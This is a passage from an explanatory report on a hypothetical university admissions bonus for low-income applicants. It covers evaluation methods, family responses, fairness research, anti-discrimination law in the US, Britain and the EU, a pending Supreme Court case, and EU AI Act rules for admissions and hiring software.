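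The simulation is the cheapest study, because the university already has last year's files. Its weak point, as in Chile, is forecasting grades for students with unusually low scores. The university could collect the missing evidence by adding 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second, and tracking how the new students do. It could also draw lots among applicants within a few points of the cutoff. Lee and colleagues found that the ranking there is partly chance, and a lottery would produce two groups whose later records the university could compare fairly.

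If the bonus comes with a named scholarship, someone like Dana may list it on her CV. An audit study could test the narrower question of whether that line reduces her chance of an interview, by sending employers invented CVs with and without it.

Synthetic applicants are useful for testing the language models that some colleges now use to read essays. The small models in the experiment with 30,000 invented applicants already favoured first-generation applicants, so adding a 30-point bonus could count the same disadvantage twice. The university could run pairs of applications that differ only in family background through its software and see whether the gap is 30 points or 60. This test avoids the circularity problem because it examines the software, not real applicants.

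### What changes once the policy starts

Most of these studies assume that other people's behaviour stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 poor students applied last year, 100 got offers and 40 enrolled. A simulation predicts that the bonus would have raised offers to 180. How many of those 180 would enrol depends on things the simulation cannot predict.

| What else happens | Poor applicants | Offers | Enrolled |
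|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 180 | 72 |
| None of the 80 extra students accepts | 1,000 | 180 | 40 |
| A quarter more poor students apply, equally strong | 1,250 | 225 | 90 |
| A rival adopts the same bonus, and acceptances fall to 30% | 1,000 | 180 | 54 |

The third row leaves out a small rise in the cutoff as more strong applicants compete for the same places. The second row is roughly what happened with Landscape, which increased offers to students from the most disadvantaged areas but not their enrolment.

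A promise of aid can greatly increase applications. *Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) tested a letter from the University of Michigan that promised high-achieving, low-income students four years of free tuition if they were admitted. Of the students who received it, 68% applied and 27% enrolled, compared with 26% and 12% of similar students who did not. Most would have qualified for that much aid anyway, so the letter mainly let them know in advance. An admissions bonus that appears only in a university's rules will probably not have this effect, but one that the university announces with a firm promise of money might do much better than the simulation suggests.

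A student can enrol at only one college, so a university that recruits 20 poor students who would otherwise have gone to a similar university nearby improves its own figures but not the country's. A study of one college cannot distinguish those 20 from students who would otherwise have gone to a much weaker college or none.

Employers may also change how they judge the degree. The early-career earnings gains under California's top-4% policy and the Rio de Janeiro quota suggest that employers did not heavily discount graduates admitted under these policies. But a loss of prestige among employers, along with weaker learning and contacts, could explain why the highest-ranked students in Rio earned less.

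### How families respond

A measure of disadvantage becomes less accurate once decisions depend on it. In *Jockeying for Position*, Cullen, Long and Reback (2013) found that under the Texas top-10% admissions guarantee, some students who could have gone to a more competitive magnet school chose their neighbourhood school instead, where a high rank was easier to get. These students typically took top-10% places from minority classmates.

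In Brazil, how people respond to an admissions preference seems to depend on the size of the reward. *Redistribution Without Distortion* (Estevan, Gall and Morin, 2019) studies a university that added points to the exam scores of applicants from public schools, much like the invented bonus. Places shifted towards poorer applicants, with little sign that people prepared for the exam differently. But after the 2012 quota law, some families moved their children from private to public schools, according to Mello's *Affirmative Action and the Choice of Schools* (2023). This may be because the law reserved half the places in the whole federal system, whereas one university's bonus is rarely worth changing schools for.

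Families can also change a child's legal status without moving the child. ProPublica Illinois's 2019 article *Parents Are Giving Up Custody of Their Kids to Get Need-Based College Financial Aid* reported that some well-off parents near Chicago had given up legal guardianship of their teenagers to relatives or friends, so that the students could claim financial aid on their own small incomes. An income check would not catch this legal manoeuvre unless it also covered who had supported the student.

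Giving a bonus meant for poor applicants to even a small share of better-off ones does harm, because better-off applicants usually outnumber poor ones. In a pool of 200 poor and 800 better-off applicants, if all the poor applicants and 5% of the better-off ones get the bonus, 40 of the 240 recipients, or one in six, should not have it.

Some measures of disadvantage are harder to manipulate than others. Tax records are hard to fake, although self-employed parents can move income from one year to another. Families can appear disadvantaged on a neighbourhood measure by renting a flat in a poor area or using a relative's address. Nobody can change the job a parent had when the applicant was 14, but few institutions could check the answer, so the Social Mobility Commission's recommended question about it works well for monitoring but badly for awarding points.

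### What people call fair

A bonus also needs public support, which depends partly on what people know about the applicants. *Can selecting the most qualified candidate be unfair?* (Goya-Tocchetto, Kay and Payne, 2024) reports five experiments with 3,318 participants. In two of them, according to the University at Buffalo's *Equity in employment* (2024), participants read about a hiring or promotion decision based on merit. Half learned nothing else, while the other half learned that one candidate had grown up with socioeconomic disadvantages and another with advantages.

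Participants who knew the candidates' backgrounds thought the process was significantly less fair and offered less equal opportunity. This was true of liberals and conservatives alike, which is surprising given how much they disagree about diversity programmes. In further experiments, giving participants general information about how low family income limits education and careers had similar results. Knowing about the disparities also made people more supportive of measures for class diversity, such as removing the names of prestigious universities from CVs or giving less weight to internships.

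These results are encouraging for the governors, but less so than they look. The participants read about other people's jobs, and none of them stood to lose a place. The measures in those examples also change the criteria for everybody, while a bonus gives points only to some applicants, and people may well object to that more.

Judging a process unfair doesn't necessarily lead people to choose a different applicant. In Munguia Gomez's experiments, most people asked to choose between two applicants took the richer one with the higher score, although they could see both incomes. Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues measured judgements of a process, so their participants might still have hired the same candidate while feeling worse about it.

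### Is class protected?

The invented bonus treats people differently because of family income, which the law allows in most places. The Justice Department's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) does not include class among the characteristics that American federal law protects, and neither do the employment laws. The Supreme Court held in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973) that treating poor people differently does not call for the strict review that courts apply to race. A public university therefore needs only a rational reason to prefer poor applicants, though the same gap in the law also lets a college prefer rich ones.

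Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, but not class. An employer who rejects a candidate for sounding working-class does not break the Act, unless the accent also marks the candidate's ethnic or national origin. A university's class preference could still be unlawful indirect discrimination if it put an ethnic group, for example, at a disadvantage and the university could not show that it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act also includes a duty on public bodies to consider socioeconomic inequality in strategic decisions, but this duty gives rejected applicants no right to sue. Scotland and Wales have brought it into force, and Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to do the same for England.

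The EU's anti-discrimination directives cover sex, race and ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also bans discrimination based on "social origin", "property" and "birth". But it binds only EU institutions and, when they apply EU law, member states, so it seldom helps someone rejected by a private employer. Some countries have stronger rules, including France, which bans discrimination against people whose economic situation makes them particularly vulnerable.

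### When a class preference counts as a racial one

In the United States, the legal risk comes from the overlap between class and race. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had broken the law by considering applicants' race. NASSP, an association of school principals, explains that strict scrutiny requires a racial classification to be "narrowly tailored" to meet a "compelling state interest". The Court found the universities' aims, such as training future leaders, too vague for judges to measure. It still allowed applicants to write about how race had affected their lives, but warned colleges not to use essays to bring the old system back. The ruling did not forbid class preferences, but it also did not settle whether a college may adopt them partly because it expects to admit more Black and Hispanic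 students.

A July 2025 Justice Department memo treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an institution chose it because it correlates with race or another protected characteristic, or uses it with the intent to favour or disfavour a protected group. The memo expressly applies this test to socioeconomic status, first-generation status and geographic diversity. Under the memo, a scholarship must not target first-generation students if the aim is to bring in more students of a particular race. It recommends using academic merit or financial hardship instead, applied without regard to demographic goals.

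Whether the 30-point bonus is lawful would therefore depend on why the governors adopted it. Under the memo, the bonus is acceptable if their minutes record that poor applicants had less chance to prepare, but not if they record a wish to keep the Black share of the class at 12%, even though the same applicants would get the same points. DLA Piper's *DOJ memo provides guidance on prohibited discrimination practices for federal contractors* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the memo is not binding but shows how the department will interpret the law. The memo also warns that unlawful practices could cost an institution its federal grants, so few universities will treat it as optional.

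The memo recommends that institutions evaluate neutral criteria for proxy effects and document what they find. This is awkward to follow because an admissions office that does so will produce a table of how often each racial group meets each criterion, and the department cited a slide of that kind against the UC Davis medical school.

The Justice Department has continued to apply its position, accusing Duke University's law school in August 2026 of favouring Black applicants. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's civil rights division, said that using "diversity" essays to identify preferred races was still illegal discrimination (Fortune, *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants*, 2026). In November the Justice and Education departments withdrew seven civil rights guidance documents, some of them written to help colleges with race-conscious admissions (The EDU Ledger,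 *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents*, 2026).

### The Maryland case

Courts may soon have to look at such preferences more closely. On October 19, 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. About a decade ago the county began considering poverty at applicants' schools. Its current policy in effect gives a bonus for attending a poorer school. Students enter a lottery if they score high enough on a standardised test, and those from more affluent schools need a higher score, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026).

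Asian American students are concentrated in the county's affluent schools, and their share of places fell. Parents sued in 2020, arguing that the county designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. According to their complaint, quoted by K-12 Dive, the Asian American share at one selective school dropped from 45.6% to 31.5% while the county was testing the policy. The county describes the policy as a colourblind lottery.

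In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court will decide whether someone who challenges a neutral policy as racially discriminatory must show that the targeted group did worse overall "relative to its share of the applicant pool". The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students' share of places was still at least as large as their share of applications.

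Suppose a group makes up 40% of applicants and holds 55% of places. Officials write in emails that this share is too high, and choose a neutral policy that cuts it to 45%. Under the lower courts' test, the group cannot sue, because its 45% share of places still exceeds its 40% share of applicants. The parents argue that courts should also look at other evidence of discrimination, such as the emails and the ten-point drop.

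The Court has avoided the subject until now. In February 2024 it declined to hear a similar challenge to a selective high school in Virginia. That December it declined another from Boston, where Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that the city had already replaced the policy, according to Education Week (2024). Richard Kahlenberg, who has long urged schools to consider class instead of race, was relieved by the Virginia decision. He told ABA Journal that a ruling against race-neutral plans because one of their goals was racial diversity would have been "a disaster" and could have affected 171 school districts that consider socioeconomic factors.

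A win for the parents would only revive their lawsuit, and they would still have to prove intent. But it would make it easier to take a university to trial over a class preference. The university would then have to hand over its emails, and some universities would drop the preference to avoid that. If the county wins, a university could defend a bonus by showing that every racial group gets at least its share of the places. The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026 and the county's on January 19, 2027, so a ruling will probably come by the summer.

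### European rules on AI in admissions and hiring

The EU regulates the software as well as the choice of criteria. Its AI Act classes systems that decide who gets into a college, or that filter and evaluate job applicants, as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The new date for systems in employment and education is December 2, 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas confirms.

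A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so a recruiter could keep using a screening tool from 2026 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The same regulation lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. This will help audits by ethnic origin or disability but not audits by class, because parental occupation does not count as sensitive data and ordinary privacy rules already apply to it. It is less certain whether providers must look for class bias. The Act's bias checks cover discrimination that EU law prohibits, which leaves class out, but they also cover harm to fundamental rights, and the Charter bans discrimination by social origin.

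The invented university's bonus would probably fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would cover a model that learned from past decisions how to rank the same applicants.
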